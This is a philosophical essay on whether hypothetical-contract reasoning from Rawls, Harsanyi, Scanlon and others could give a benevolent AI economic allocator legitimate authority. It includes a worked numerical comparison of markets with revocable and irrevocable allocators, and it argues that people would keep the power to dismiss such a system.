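# Hypothetical contract arguments for authorizing a benevolent AI allocator

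## What the argument claims and what it has to show

Social contract theory bases the legitimacy of a government, or of a society's basic rules, on an agreement among the people who live under them. In older versions, people had supposedly made this agreement. Many later versions ask only what people would agree to under suitable conditions, which philosophers call a hypothetical contract. They have mostly applied this idea to states, constitutions and principles of justice, but it can also be used to argue for giving an AI system the power to decide who gets what.

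An AI allocator, as the term is used here, is a system that would distribute goods, services and productive resources across a whole economy. When an apartment falls vacant, the allocator picks the household that moves in. In a cold week it sets how much electricity goes to a hospital, an aluminum smelter and a street of homes. It decides which patient has an operation first, and whether a plot of land or a data center goes to people who want to make insulin or to people who want to make films. At present prices settle most of these questions, and legislatures, agencies and waiting lists settle much of the rest. The case for the allocator starts from the assumption that it would do better than any of them. It is assumed to be competent, so it knows what people need and foresees the effects of its decisions. It is also assumed to be benevolent, so it aims at people's good, and nobody has turned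 it to private ends. These are large assumptions, and what people would agree to depends heavily on the assumption of benevolence, but granting them separates the question of whether the allocator has authority from the question of whether it might malfunction.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, raises a similar idea in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He asks how people will live once AI is so cheap and so broadly effective that most of them can no longer contribute much to the economy. One possibility is a capitalist economy of AI systems that give resources to humans according to what those systems think it makes sense to reward, on a judgment "ultimately derived from human values". He does not endorse this idea. He lists it beside a universal basic income, an economy run on "Whuffie points" (a reputation currency from science fiction) and the chance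 that human work keeps its value, and warns that all of these have "tons of possible problems". In a note he also doubts the competence assumption, since he suspects that economies are too complex for anything but mostly decentralized management. He includes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's reply that firms such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralized process could.

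Even if the allocator really is that good, its skill would not put it in charge. The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of inferring that others must do as someone says because she knows better. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies the point to superintelligent governors and adds that no established literature directly addresses even a limited governing role for one. A contract looks like a way to get from knowing better to having the right to decide, but few authors defend this exact argument for an AI allocator. Its parts come from contract theorists, above all John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, who made them for other purposes, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole argument to either.

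Critics have long suspected that the contract adds nothing to the argument. Jean Hampton suggested that hypothetical consent, as Rawls and others use it, implies a "Platonic conception of political authority", after the *Republic*, in which Plato argues for rule by specially virtuous philosopher kings. An AI allocator is a reasonable modern counterpart to a philosopher king. If Hampton is right, a defender who starts from agreement may be left with only the claim that the wise and good should rule, to which Estlund's objection applies.

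### The two premises

The argument is short:

- *Agreement premise:* people in the specified conditions would agree to the AI allocator.
- *Authority premise:* if they would agree, the allocator has authority over actual people.
- *Conclusion:* the allocator has authority over actual people.

Authority here means a right to issue directions that others are obligated to follow. The "specified conditions" vary by theory. Rawls imagines people choosing behind a veil of ignorance, where they do not know their own talents, wealth, tastes or place in society. Scanlon's parties know who they are and look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

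The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to deny at least one of them, and each can be false while the other is true. Even if everyone in the specified conditions would choose the allocator, that choice may not bind actual people. A landlord who correctly predicts that a tenant would accept a swap to a sunnier apartment does not thereby gain the right to move her furniture. Ronald Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all challenges the authority premise, that hypothetical agreement binds people. But even if that premise is true, the choosers might reject the allocator. They might prefer markets with a generous basic income, hand over the power grid but keep control of medicine, or refuse any ruler they could not later dismiss. The premise would then give authority to whatever they would have chosen instead of the allocator.

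The premises are also in tension, because "the specified conditions" has to mean the same thing in both. The argument can't rely on idealized choosers in one premise and ordinary citizens in the other. If the choosers are free of bias, ignorance and stubbornness, it is easier to believe that they would all agree. But they also resemble actual people less, so it is harder to see why their choice should settle anything for a nurse who would have voted no.

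### Express, tacit and hypothetical consent

A tenant who signs a lease gives express consent. When the chair of a board meeting proposes a date, asks for objections and hears none, the silent members consent tacitly. Both are forms of actual consent, because the tenant's signature and the members' silence count as agreeing. Surgeons who operate on an unconscious accident victim rely on hypothetical consent. She has not agreed to the operation, but she would have if she had been able to.

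Express consent would be the most straightforward basis for an AI allocator's authority, but it is also the hardest to get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that if only consent can subject one person to another's commands, and people rarely consent to political institutions, then perhaps no state is legitimate. An allocator that relied on express consent would have no authority over anyone who refused, and a system meant to run a whole economy cannot easily work around those people.

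Tacit consent seems easier to establish, since people who move into the assigned apartment and switch on the lights have presumably gone along with the arrangement. The philosopher A. John Simmons allows this kind of inference only if everyone understands the behavior as consent, it is clear how and when to consent, consenting is not difficult, and dissent does not have overly harmful consequences. At least the last condition is not met when the allocator is someone's only source of heat. David Hume made the point with a man who is carried onto a ship against his will and stays aboard because the alternative is a stormy sea. Nobody can read his staying as consent to the captain's command. One reply is that people often do bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as when they buy health insurance or when soldiers promise to lay down their arms. That is true, but the insurance buyer and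 the soldier know that they are making a commitment, while someone who switches on a light usually doesn't think of it as one.

Lea Brilmayer adds that silence counts as consent only if the person making the proposal has standing to make it. In her version of the board meeting, a window washer comes in and makes the chair's proposal, and the members' silence doesn't commit them to anything. A company that announced an AI allocator and invited objections within thirty days would be in much the same position as the window washer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that where no authority yet exists, anyone may make a proposal and treat silence as consent. That may be right, but it doesn't cover countries that already have working governments.

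Much of the appeal of hypothetical consent is that it requires no actual consent, express or tacit. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), Simmons divides it into ideal consent (what fully rational persons would agree to), counterfactual consent (what real persons could or would have agreed to if pressed) and dispositional consent (what real persons would have agreed to had they been able). The accident victim's consent is dispositional, and Simmons thinks that only this kind justifies anything *by consent*. In his view, appeals to the other two are attempts to show that an arrangement is best or acceptable whatever anyone consents to. Contract arguments for an AI allocator rely mostly on idealized choosers. If Simmons is right, they are arguments about the allocator's merits, and the talk of agreement adds nothing. Defenders of hypothetical consent dispute this.

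Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, apply the three kinds of consent to governments' existing uses of AI. They examine what kinds of consent and legitimacy five contract theorists each require. They divide legitimacy into procedural (authority follows established rules), moral-substantive (it meets standards such as fairness) and recognitional (the people under it accept its right to govern). They call express consent "explicit". Their readings on consent are roughly as follows.

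| Theorist | Express consent | Tacit consent | Hypothetical consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Hobbes | A founding covenant that authorizes the sovereign permanently | Continued obedience, often from necessity | An early form: rational people would submit out of fear |
| John Locke | Voluntarily joining a political society | Use of public goods, with a right to leave | Only for governments that protect rights |
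| Jean-Jacques Rousseau | Taking part in legislation | Not enough | Equal participation assumed in the general will |
| John Rawls | The original position | Marginal | The central device |
| Robert Nozick | Voluntary association | Not resisting a protective association | Rejected |

Rawls's original position is listed under express consent, which is odd because it is an imagined situation of choice in which nobody has actually consented to anything.

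Chung and Schiff find that current AI governance falls short by all five theories, with deficits in accountability, participation, rights protection, fairness and freedom from coercion. They also find that no single theory is adequate. Locke's right to leave, for instance, is of little use when tax filing, identity checks and welfare all run through the same systems. They consider the deficits structural and attribute them to the opacity and cross-border reach of AI systems, private control, and the practical impossibility of opting out. They propose a hybrid that combines a named and legally accountable authority for each system (from Hobbes), reversible decisions where rights are at stake (Locke), citizen assemblies (Rousseau), tests for unequal impact (Rawls) and practical alternatives for people who want to avoid the system (Nozick). Where opting out is infeasible, they suggest that procedural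 safeguards might substitute for explicit consent by approximating the conditions under which people could give it.

The study compares theories and reports no new measurements. It treats AI as an intermediary in human government, never as the ruler, and its cases include welfare eligibility, predictive policing and credit scoring. Assuming a competent and well-meaning allocator would remove some of the faults it describes, such as health care systems rationing resources on the basis of biased training data. But the assumption would not give people a way to leave, or mean that anyone had asked for their consent.

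### Four meanings of "authorize"

A defender who establishes both premises still has to say what the agreement authorizes. Suppose the allocator assigns a vacant apartment to one family, and a neighbor believes, perhaps correctly, that his own family needs it more.

In its weakest sense, to "authorize" an allocator is only to justify it by giving good reasons to have one. Simmons (1999), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, similarly describes justifying the state as showing that some realizable type of state is morally permissible and preferable to every feasible alternative without a state. Justifying a type of allocator in this way does not yet establish anything about the relation between a particular allocator and a particular person.

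A defender might also mean that people may install the allocator. This requires more argument, because permission depends on who installs it and what they do to others in the process. Simmons draws an example from Nozick, who argues that a minimal state, one that only protects people and enforces their rights, is justified. If someone imposed such a state on a population entirely by force, it would be the right type of state but would have no greater right to enforce justice than some group of its own subjects. Installing an allocator requires taking control of apartments, power stations and hospitals that already have owners and managers. The defender must show that an agreement nobody made permits the installers to do that despite protests.

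The authority premise is that the allocator may issue binding directions. The installers might be permitted to run the allocator even if everyone else were free to ignore it. A power to bind is also a power to create duties, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Most theorists hold that such a direction gives people a reason to comply that does not depend on its content. If the allocator has this power, the neighbor must keep out of the apartment because the allocator assigned it to someone else, even if he is right about whose need is greater. Good reasons for having an allocator do not establish that it has this power. Simmons says of limited states that the fact that one is justified may give people reasons to consent to it, but nobody can simply assume that they have consented.

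Finally, "authorize" might mean that the allocator may enforce its directions, by eviction or by cutting off the power. Hughes (2013), in *Law and the Entitlement to Coerce*, argues that the right to bind people does not automatically include the right to coerce them, and his main example is rules for allocating physical resources. He imagines a society of morally very good people in which a deliberative body publishes a code of property rules and revises it in response to objections. Most people follow the code, and because everyone needs a single system, it binds even those who would have preferred another. The rules are law even though nobody in this society needs to use or threaten force. In less virtuous societies, Hughes holds, the right to coerce depends on how much people would comply without coercion, on what enforcement would do, and on whether a given rule matters enough to justify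 machinery that will inevitably risk injuring innocent people. A well-meaning allocator with excellent data would presumably evict the wrong household less often than a housing office does, but it would still sometimes make that mistake.

Robert Ladenson would not put the steps in this order, because he thinks a government can be justified in enforcing directives that nobody has a duty to obey. Someone who wants an allocator to run an economy probably wants both a duty to obey and justified enforcement, and so needs something like what Simmons calls legitimacy. This is an exclusive right to impose duties, to have people comply with them, and to use coercion if they don't. The imagined choosers would have to accept all of this as part of the terms. They might well agree to an allocator that publishes binding assignments but refuse one that can also enforce them.

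## What people would choose behind a veil of ignorance

Landlords and families on a housing waiting list would probably disagree about letting an AI assign apartments, and each group's answer would reflect what it stood to gain or lose. The veil of ignorance removes that influence by hiding from people which group they belong to. They don't know their society's history either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains that they do know general facts from psychology, economics and other sciences, and that they know they share certain fundamental interests.

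Behind the veil of ignorance, the case for the allocator looks strong. A chooser doesn't know whether she will own a building or wait for a room in one, whether she will be healthy, or whether anyone will pay for what she is good at. Rawls (1999) writes in *A Theory of Justice* (first published in 1971) that a competitive price system ignores needs and so cannot be the only means of distribution. Taxes and transfers help, but they sort people into rough categories. A housing benefit based on income and family size may ignore a child whose asthma gets worse in a damp room, whereas a competent allocator would know about the child.

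The case gets stronger if most people can no longer contribute much to the economy, which is the situation Amodei asks about. A chooser who might turn out to be anyone would then probably have little to sell. The defender also assumes a competent and benevolent allocator, which removes two common reasons for preferring markets to planners, that planners know too little and that they may misuse their power. Everyone behind the veil has the same information, so an argument that convinces one of them should convince the rest.

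This leaves out how the chooser weighs the lives she might get against each other. The two best-known answers lead to very different choices.

### Equal chances or the worst case

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, describes a man who prefers capitalism because he knows that he is a wealthy capitalist and would be a minor official under socialism. That is only a personal preference. For Harsanyi it becomes a moral judgment if the man chooses as though he had the same chance of taking anyone's place, from the best-off person to the worst-off. A rational person in this position maximizes expected utility: she multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total. In a society of n people with utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, her expected utility is

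(1/n)u₁ + (1/n)u₂ + … + (1/n)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

which is simply the average. So she picks the system with the highest average utility.

The person choosing behind the veil has to compare one person's utility with another's. Harsanyi has her imagine living in each person's circumstances with that person's tastes. She would judge a dormitory menu heavy in fish, for example, by whether the students like fish. He concedes that people often get these comparisons wrong, but he thinks that someone who fully understood the psychological laws behind people's preferences, and knew enough about each person, could make them without error. A competent allocator would come closer to this ideal than any legislature, so Harsanyi's theory suits the allocator's defenders unusually well.

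Rawls thinks the choosers have reason to use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. He thinks this rule makes sense only when the chooser has little basis for judging how likely the outcomes are, cares little about gaining more than the minimum she can secure, and faces other options that could turn out in ways she could hardly accept. He argues that the original position has all these features to a high degree. The choosers know nothing about what their society is like or their place in it, and they can secure a satisfactory minimum by choosing his two principles of justice. The first principle guarantees everyone the same basic liberties. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they are attached to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged, a requirement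 called the "difference principle".

Rawls rejects the assumption that each party has an equal chance of being anyone in society, because nothing the parties know supports it. It rests only on the principle of insufficient reason, under which a person without evidence treats all possibilities as equally likely. He adds that the parties want their decision to seem responsible to their descendants, and that people are more reluctant to take great risks for their descendants than for themselves.

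Harsanyi thinks that maximin leads to absurd decisions because it bases every choice on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Suppose that a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. A maximin chooser must therefore stay, however much he wants the Chicago job. He could never cross a street, for the same reason.

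Rawls can accept most of this, since he discusses a similar difficulty. In his example, one option yields either nothing or n, and another yields either 1/n or 1. A maximin chooser always takes the second option because it guarantees at least 1/n, and Rawls agrees that this becomes irrational once n is large enough. He replies that people choosing principles for a whole society do not face such options. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, a later critique, acknowledges that he rejects maximin as a general rule for choice under uncertainty and does not require the parties to rely on it.

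Harsanyi's argument about probabilities is harder to dismiss. Suppose someone is offered a free bet that pays $100 either if a candidate wins an election or if he loses, and she can choose which. Refusing both would be irrational. If she bets on the candidate, she is treating his chance of winning as at least one half, even if she has never estimated it. In the same way, Harsanyi argues, a maximin chooser behaves as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly certain, and nothing justifies that belief. He also reverses the point about descendants, since everyone except the worst-off person could complain about an ancestor whose caution had deprived them of a life-saving drug.

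Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the two disagree because their models represent different ideals, not because of a technical mistake about decision theory. He takes the model without probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and the model with equal chances to represent an ideal of impersonality by aggregating individual utilities. If he is right, the question of what "rational people" would choose has no single answer until the defender says which ideal the choosers represent, and laboratory studies of the veil could not supply that answer by themselves.

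### A worked example

Suppose that under any system half the population is better off than the other half, and that a single scale measures everyone's welfare. The choosers can keep markets with taxation, install an allocator that people can later dismiss, or install one they can't dismiss. Either allocator may turn out to be good (competent and benevolent) or bad. In the illustrative numbers below, each pair gives the welfare of the better-off half, then that of the worse-off half.

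| Option | If the allocator is good | If it is bad | Average if good | Average if bad | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets with taxation | 80 / 40 | 80 / 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Revocable allocator | 90 / 70 | 60 / 30 | 80 | 45 | 30 |
| Irrevocable allocator | 100 / 80 | 10 / 0 | 90 | 5 | 0 |

The revocable allocator does slightly less good, perhaps because reviews and votes slow it down, but it also does much less harm, because people can get rid of it. If the choosers believe that there is a 90% chance of a good allocator, the expected averages are:

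- Markets: 60
- Revocable allocator: 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 45 = 76.5
- Irrevocable allocator: 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 5 = 81.5

Harsanyi's chooser picks the irrevocable allocator. A maximin chooser keeps markets because their worst outcome is 40, while the worst outcomes of the other two options are 30 and 0. The two choosers rank the three options in opposite orders.

How confident does Harsanyi's chooser have to be? Let p be the chance that the allocator is good. The expected average is 45 + 35p under the revocable allocator and 5 + 85p under the irrevocable one. This gives three thresholds:

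- The revocable allocator beats markets when 45 + 35p > 60, so when p is above 15/35, or about 43%.
- The irrevocable allocator beats markets when 5 + 85p > 60, so when p is above 55/85, or about 65%.
- The irrevocable allocator beats the revocable one when 5 + 85p > 45 + 35p, so when p is above 40/50, or 80%.

Harsanyi's chooser therefore keeps markets if the probability that the allocator is good is below 43%, takes the revocable allocator between 43% and 80%, and gives up the power to dismiss it only above 80%. That power lowers the average payoff by 10 units if the allocator is good and raises it by 40 if it is bad, so it is worth keeping unless a good allocator is more than four times as likely as a bad one.

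The 65% threshold matters only if the list of options omits the revocable allocator. Whoever writes the list can therefore affect the choice. At 70%, a chooser offered only markets and an irrevocable allocator would take the irrevocable allocator, even though a revocable one would have been better than either.

The maximin chooser keeps markets whenever p is below 100%, even at 99.9%, which is the same fault that Harsanyi found in the Chicago job case. This is especially awkward when the alternative is the revocable allocator, because she gives up an almost certain gain of 30 units for the worse-off half to avoid a tiny chance of losing 10. Rawls's own reasons for caution may not support this choice, because they concern outcomes that a person could hardly accept. A fall to 0 presumably qualifies, but a fall from 40 to 30 might not, depending on what life is like at 30. Someone who followed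 his reasons instead of the maximin rule might reject the irrevocable allocator but accept the revocable one.

Other rules for choosing without known probabilities also tend to favor the revocable allocator. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four such criteria, including maximin. The others give these results:

- *Insufficient reason:* the chooser treats good and bad as equally likely. The averages are 60 for markets, 62.5 for the revocable allocator and 47.5 for the irrevocable one, so she takes the revocable one.
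- *Minimax regret:* she works out how far each option could fall short of whatever would have been best, and minimizes the largest shortfall. If people stay in the same half under every system, the largest shortfalls are 40 for markets, 20 for the revocable allocator and 70 for the irrevocable one. She takes the revocable one again.
- *Hurwicz's criterion:* she gives some weight to each option's best outcome and the rest to its worst. She keeps markets if the best outcome gets less than half the weight, takes the revocable allocator if it gets between a half and three quarters, and takes the irrevocable one above that.

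But rejecting Harsanyi's theory of justice does not guarantee a cautious answer. Maximin is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and Rawls warns against confusing it with the difference principle, which is a principle of justice. *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* adds that the difference principle can mean very different things depending on whether one evaluates final outcomes. One could instead evaluate the worse-off half's expectations. With a 90% chance of a good allocator, these are 40 under markets, 66 under the revocable allocator and 72 under the irrevocable one. So a person who cared only about the worse-off half could still choose the irrevocable allocator if she trusted the 90% estimate.

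### What happens if benevolence is certain

If the choosers are certain that the allocator is good, the averages are 60, 80 and 90, and the worst outcomes are 40, 70 and 80, so both Harsanyi's chooser and the maximin chooser take the irrevocable allocator. They hardly need a rule, and people could choose it without a veil, because each half does better under the irrevocable allocator than under anything else. Even someone who moved from the better-off half under markets to the worse-off half under the allocator would still have 80 units.

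If the choosers behind the veil are told to assume that the allocator is benevolent, that assumption settles their choice, and their agreement adds nothing to the argument. This comes close to confirming Hampton's suspicion that the contract is a roundabout way of saying that the wise and good should rule. The choosers also have no reason to keep their main protection, the power to dismiss the allocator, because the argument's defender has told them to assume that they will never need it.

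The assumption also means the argument can prove, at most, that the choosers would agree to an allocator that is certain to be good for as long as it is in charge. People deciding about a real system can only estimate how likely it is to be benevolent. If the estimate is 79%, even Harsanyi's chooser insists on being able to dismiss the allocator. The defender therefore can't apply an agreement that assumed certainty to a system that is only probably benevolent.

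Knowing that an allocator is benevolent isn't enough to know how it would decide. Harsanyi imagines a doctor who has two pneumonia patients and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Harsanyi says that the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate, while he thinks, in line with common sense, that it should go to the patient who would recover fully. An allocator that wished both patients well would still need another principle to choose between them. As Rawls points out more generally, benevolence aims at the good of the people one cares about and offers no guidance when their claims conflict.

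Rawls can answer the antibiotic example, because he means the difference principle for a society's major institutions. It applies to the prospects of representative groups, and he denies that social justice consists of dividing things at will among given individuals. But dividing things among individuals is a large part of an allocator's work. A defender who borrowed the difference principle would need another rule for individual cases, and the choosers would have to agree to that rule too.

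### Liberty, finality and the strains of commitment

So far the example has treated welfare as the only thing that matters. If a single number captures all of it, choosers can trade freedom for comfort at some rate. But Rawls's choosers refuse to accept less liberty, or unequal liberty, in return for economic gains once their society can effectively establish the basic liberties. These include liberty of conscience, freedom of thought, liberty of the person and equal political rights. Rawls makes an exception for societies whose circumstances do not yet allow such rights, but only for limits that prepare the way for full liberty. A society that could build an AI allocator would have trouble claiming this exception.

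The choosers give liberty priority because they think of themselves as people who can change their aims, and they want to protect their ability to do so. Much of an allocator's work, such as deciding how much power a smelter gets, doesn't threaten that ability, but assigning people to jobs or refusing resources to newspapers would. An irrevocable allocator also permanently removes economic policy from voters' control, however well it behaves. Everyone would lose the same amount of political liberty, but Rawls counts a liberty that is less extensive than it should be as a violation, even if everyone has it equally. The defender could respond by proposing an allocator that left all of these liberties alone, but it would probably have to be revocable and might fall short of the figures in the table.

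Rawls also requires principles of justice to be general, so they cannot single out a person by name. This excludes "everyone is to serve Pericles' interests", and it would presumably exclude "everyone is to follow the system that this company built". A defender could propose that people follow whichever system would allocate best. That might pass, because Rawls accepts Locke's principle of obeying one's creator as perfectly general, even though Locke thought only God fit the description. But then the choosers have agreed only to a description, and someone still has to show that an actual system meets it.

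The agreement in the original position is also final. The parties choose for themselves and their descendants, and Rawls writes that "there is no second chance". However, they permanently fix only a set of principles, and later generations can replace an institution that turns out not to satisfy those principles. An irrevocable allocator would make the choice of institution final too, so people could not undo it if they had picked the wrong system.

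Because the agreement is final, the parties must consider what Rawls calls the strains of commitment. People cannot make an agreement in good faith unless they have reason to believe they could keep it even if the worst happened. So a person could rationally choose some things that he could not agree to. A gambler can take a risk and plan to do whatever he can to recover if he loses, but someone who makes an agreement has to accept the result.

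This is a serious problem for Harsanyi's chooser when she takes the irrevocable allocator, because she accepts a 10% chance of living at 10 or 0 with no way out. That may be a good bet, but the defender also needs the agreement to support a duty to obey. The chooser would have to promise in good faith to keep complying at 0, when the allocator was ruining her life, and it is hard to believe that she could. It is much easier to promise to obey an allocator as long as people have not dismissed it.

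Even a good allocator could cause some strain if it maximized average welfare. Rawls thinks it is an extreme demand to ask less fortunate people to accept lower prospects over their whole lives because others gain more. The table shows no such losers, but it only gives figures for each half of the population, and either half may include individuals who lose, such as the cancer patient who doesn't get the antibiotic.

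The objection depends on a safer option being available. Rawls says that if all the available options carried similar risks, the parties would have to set the strains of commitment aside. The example makes markets look very safe, since they always yield 80 and 40. If most people's labor lost its value and taxation did not make up for it, the worse-off half might end up near 0 under markets too. An irrevocable allocator would then be easier to defend, although the revocable one would still be safer than both it and markets.

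### Prices, planning and fair shares

Rawls discusses economic systems directly, though he had human planners in mind. He thinks that either private ownership or socialism could be just, depending on a country's history and institutions, and that both can use markets. He opposes a command system that directs labor from the center. Markets spread economic power among many households and firms and let people choose their occupations, so he sees no need for comprehensive direct planning.

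A competent AI would weaken some of Rawls's other reasons for favoring markets. He says that distributing consumer goods without a market is administratively cumbersome, but this would hardly be a problem for a system that could track every household. He also says that perfectly competitive markets are efficient, meaning that no change could benefit someone without making someone else worse off. But he acknowledges that real markets seldom if ever meet the conditions for perfect competition, so an AI allocator might come closer to efficiency than they do.

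The objections about liberty are stronger. Rawls doubts that a society with equal earnings could avoid some of the illiberal features of a command system, because it would need another way to fill necessary jobs. This would be less of a problem if machines did most of the unpleasant work, but economic power would still be concentrated in one place, even if the allocator were benevolent.

Rawls also separates the allocative function of prices, which is to direct resources to efficient uses, from their distributive function, which is to determine what income people receive for what they contribute. A socialist government can use a calculated rent to put land to good use without paying that rent to a private owner. Similarly, an AI could calculate what a megawatt-hour is worth to a hospital, a smelter and a street of homes, and leave a legislature to decide how much money each household has.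 The case for an AI allocator usually combines these functions. An AI's skill at directing resources is a good reason to let it do the calculations, but people behind the veil could accept this and still refuse to let it set anyone's income.

A deeper disagreement is about what makes a distribution fair. Rawls says that when nobody produced the goods and nobody has a prior claim to them, it is natural to share them out according to needs and desires. He calls this allocative justice but denies that it describes the main problem of distributing an economy's output, because people produce that output together under public rules and form legitimate expectations about what they will get. In his view, if the rules are just and people have followed them, the resulting distribution is just, whatever it is.

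Rawls compares distribution in a just economy to a series of fair bets. Whatever money the players end up with is fair if they actually made the bets, but the same distribution is not fair merely because fair bets could have produced it. By the same reasoning, an allocator could not make its assignments fair by calculating what a just market would have produced. This argument depends on people having claims because of what they have done. If AI systems produced nearly everything, fewer people would have claims based on work, and the economy would look more like a stock of goods that nobody had made. Distribution by need would then be easier to defend, even on Rawls's terms.

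### Principles first, institutions later

The original position is hard to use to authorize an allocator, mainly because the parties there don't choose economic institutions. Rawls divides the application of his theory into four stages, and people learn more at each one.

| Stage | What people decide | What they know |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | Principles of justice | General social theory, but not the facts about their own society |
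| Constitutional convention | The powers of government and citizens' basic rights | Also their society's resources, economic level and political culture |
| Legislature | Laws and economic policies | The full range of general economic and social facts, but nothing about their own position |
| Application to cases | How to apply and follow the rules | Everything |

In the original position, the parties do not know what technology their society has, so they could not know that anyone had built an AI allocator or that it had a 90% chance of being good. They choose between conceptions of justice, such as the two principles and average utility. The worked example belongs to a later stage, when people know enough about the system to estimate how reliable it is.

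At that point the choice between maximin and equal chances also matters less. Delegates at the constitutional convention already have principles of justice, and they can use evidence about probabilities to look for the constitution most likely to lead to just and effective laws. But they must also protect equal political rights, and Rawls assumes that they will choose some form of constitutional democracy. That makes it difficult to write an irrevocable allocator into the constitution. Economic policy is mostly a matter for the legislature, which could pass a law adopting an allocator, and a later legislature could repeal that law.

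Rawls doesn't expect this procedure to produce a single answer. Several economic arrangements may be compatible with the principles, and people often disagree reasonably about which would work best. In such cases, he says, a policy is just if it falls within the permitted range and an authorized legislature has actually enacted it. Suppose that markets with generous transfers and a revocable allocator both fall within the range. Imagining what people would choose behind the veil does not decide between them, so a real legislature has to vote. Whether citizens must then comply is a separate question, which Rawls answers by appealing to a natural duty of justice.

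## Agreement between people who know their own position

Harsanyi's and Rawls's choosers are impartial because they don't know who they are. Other contract theorists let people keep that knowledge, so a landlord and a family on the waiting list each judge the allocator from their own position. These parties are much more like the people an allocator would govern, but they need some other reason not to simply defend what they have. For Scanlon, the reason is that each person wants to be able to justify herself to the others. Thomas Hobbes and David Gauthier start from self-interest, and their reason is that nobody can get the benefits of cooperation alone.

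### Reasonable rejection

Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it (*What We Owe to Each Other*, 1998, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*). To test an AI allocator, one first states a principle that would permit it, such as "anyone who can build a system that meets needs better than markets may put it in charge of the economy". One then finds the strongest objection that a person would have in each position people might occupy under that principle. The objection has to be her own, so she can't complain on behalf of a group or object that the world as a whole would be worse. Finally, one compares her objection with other people's objections to the alternatives. If the principle burdens her but every alternative would burden someone else more, she can't reasonably reject it.

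People can object to a principle on grounds other than lost income. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, gives great weight to the general effects of living under a principle, especially what John Stuart Mill called security. People want strangers to stay out of their homes, and they also want to be confident that strangers will stay out. An allocator that could search homes whenever it saw fit would leave people without that confidence, even if it never searched one.

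Scanlon now somewhat regrets calling his view "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. His version of the agreement premise is therefore about the reasons people have to accept or reject a principle authorizing the allocator, so it doesn't matter whether a stubborn person would refuse for a bad reason or a timid person would give in.

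### Three people under an allocator

A hypothetical allocator assigns housing, business premises and incomes, and nobody can vote on it or dismiss it. The alternative, for now, is to keep markets and taxes as they are. Under the allocator, a cleaner who shares a damp room with her two children gets a dry apartment and enough to live on. A baker loses his business because the allocator gives his premises to a clinic, though it finds him another job that pays reasonably well. A retired teacher gets a larger pension and faster medical care, but she objects that she has no say in any of it.

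The cleaner has a very strong objection to keeping markets, since they leave her and her children poor. The baker's loss is smaller, so a simple comparison favors her. But Scanlon rejects such comparisons. In Derek Parfit's example, Grey could donate an organ to White, losing a few years of life while White gains many more. Parfit took Scanlon's theory to mean that Grey must donate. Scanlon replies that if people had to hand over organs whenever someone else would gain more, White couldn't count on keeping the one he received.

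If the allocator reassigns property whenever someone else would benefit more from it, the cleaner may also have to leave her apartment as soon as a needier family appears. So she has reason to want an allocator that leaves homes and shops alone for long periods. The baker can probably reject an allocator that may take his shop at any moment, but probably not one that gives him years of notice and pays for his ovens.

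The teacher can't complain about her material position, because it has improved. She also can't simply claim a right to a say. Scanlon wants to explain rights by the reasons people have, so the teacher has to explain why a say matters to her. One vote among a hundred million gives her almost no control over the economy, but she has good reason to want to choose where she lives, to contest a decision about her operation, and to help remove an allocator that goes wrong.

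Scanlon's discussion of organs supports her. People might reasonably prefer either to be able to claim an organ if they needed one or to be sure of keeping their own. A rule that imposes one choice on everyone takes the decision away from people who could reasonably have chosen differently, and Scanlon counts their wish to decide for themselves as a reason against the rule. People could disagree in the same way about giving up control in return for comfort.

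She might also object to the attitude behind the arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes officials who have to remove hazardous waste from a city. If they warn residents, some will ignore the warning out of curiosity and damage their lungs. If they work in secret, fewer people will get hurt, but those people will have no chance to protect themselves. Contractualists hold that the officials should warn residents, partly because people have reason to object when officials hide information they think the public can't handle. An allocator that overrode people because it knew better would invite a similar complaint. It is less clear how much this complaint adds. Scanlon thinks morality is worth accepting partly because others treat certain matters as yours to control, but he doesn't count that status as a separate ground for rejecting a principle.

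If the only alternative leaves the cleaner in her damp room, the teacher's objection is probably not reasonable. Most people would presumably give up their say over the economy if they otherwise had to raise children in poverty. This suggests that poverty is the heavier burden, but it isn't conclusive, because Scanlon distinguishes what a person may choose for herself from what she may impose on others.

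But there are usually other alternatives. In the earlier example, the power to dismiss a good allocator reduces the worse-off half's gain over markets from 40 units to 30. If the cleaner belongs to that half, she keeps three quarters of her gain. It is then much more plausible that the teacher can reasonably reject an allocator that nobody can dismiss, though she still can't reasonably insist on keeping markets as they are.

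If the power to dismiss the allocator left the cleaner 25 units worse off, the answer would be much less obvious. Scanlon admits that it is often unclear whether a reason is sufficient, and that the question may sometimes have no definite answer. A defender cannot cite a verdict in those cases.

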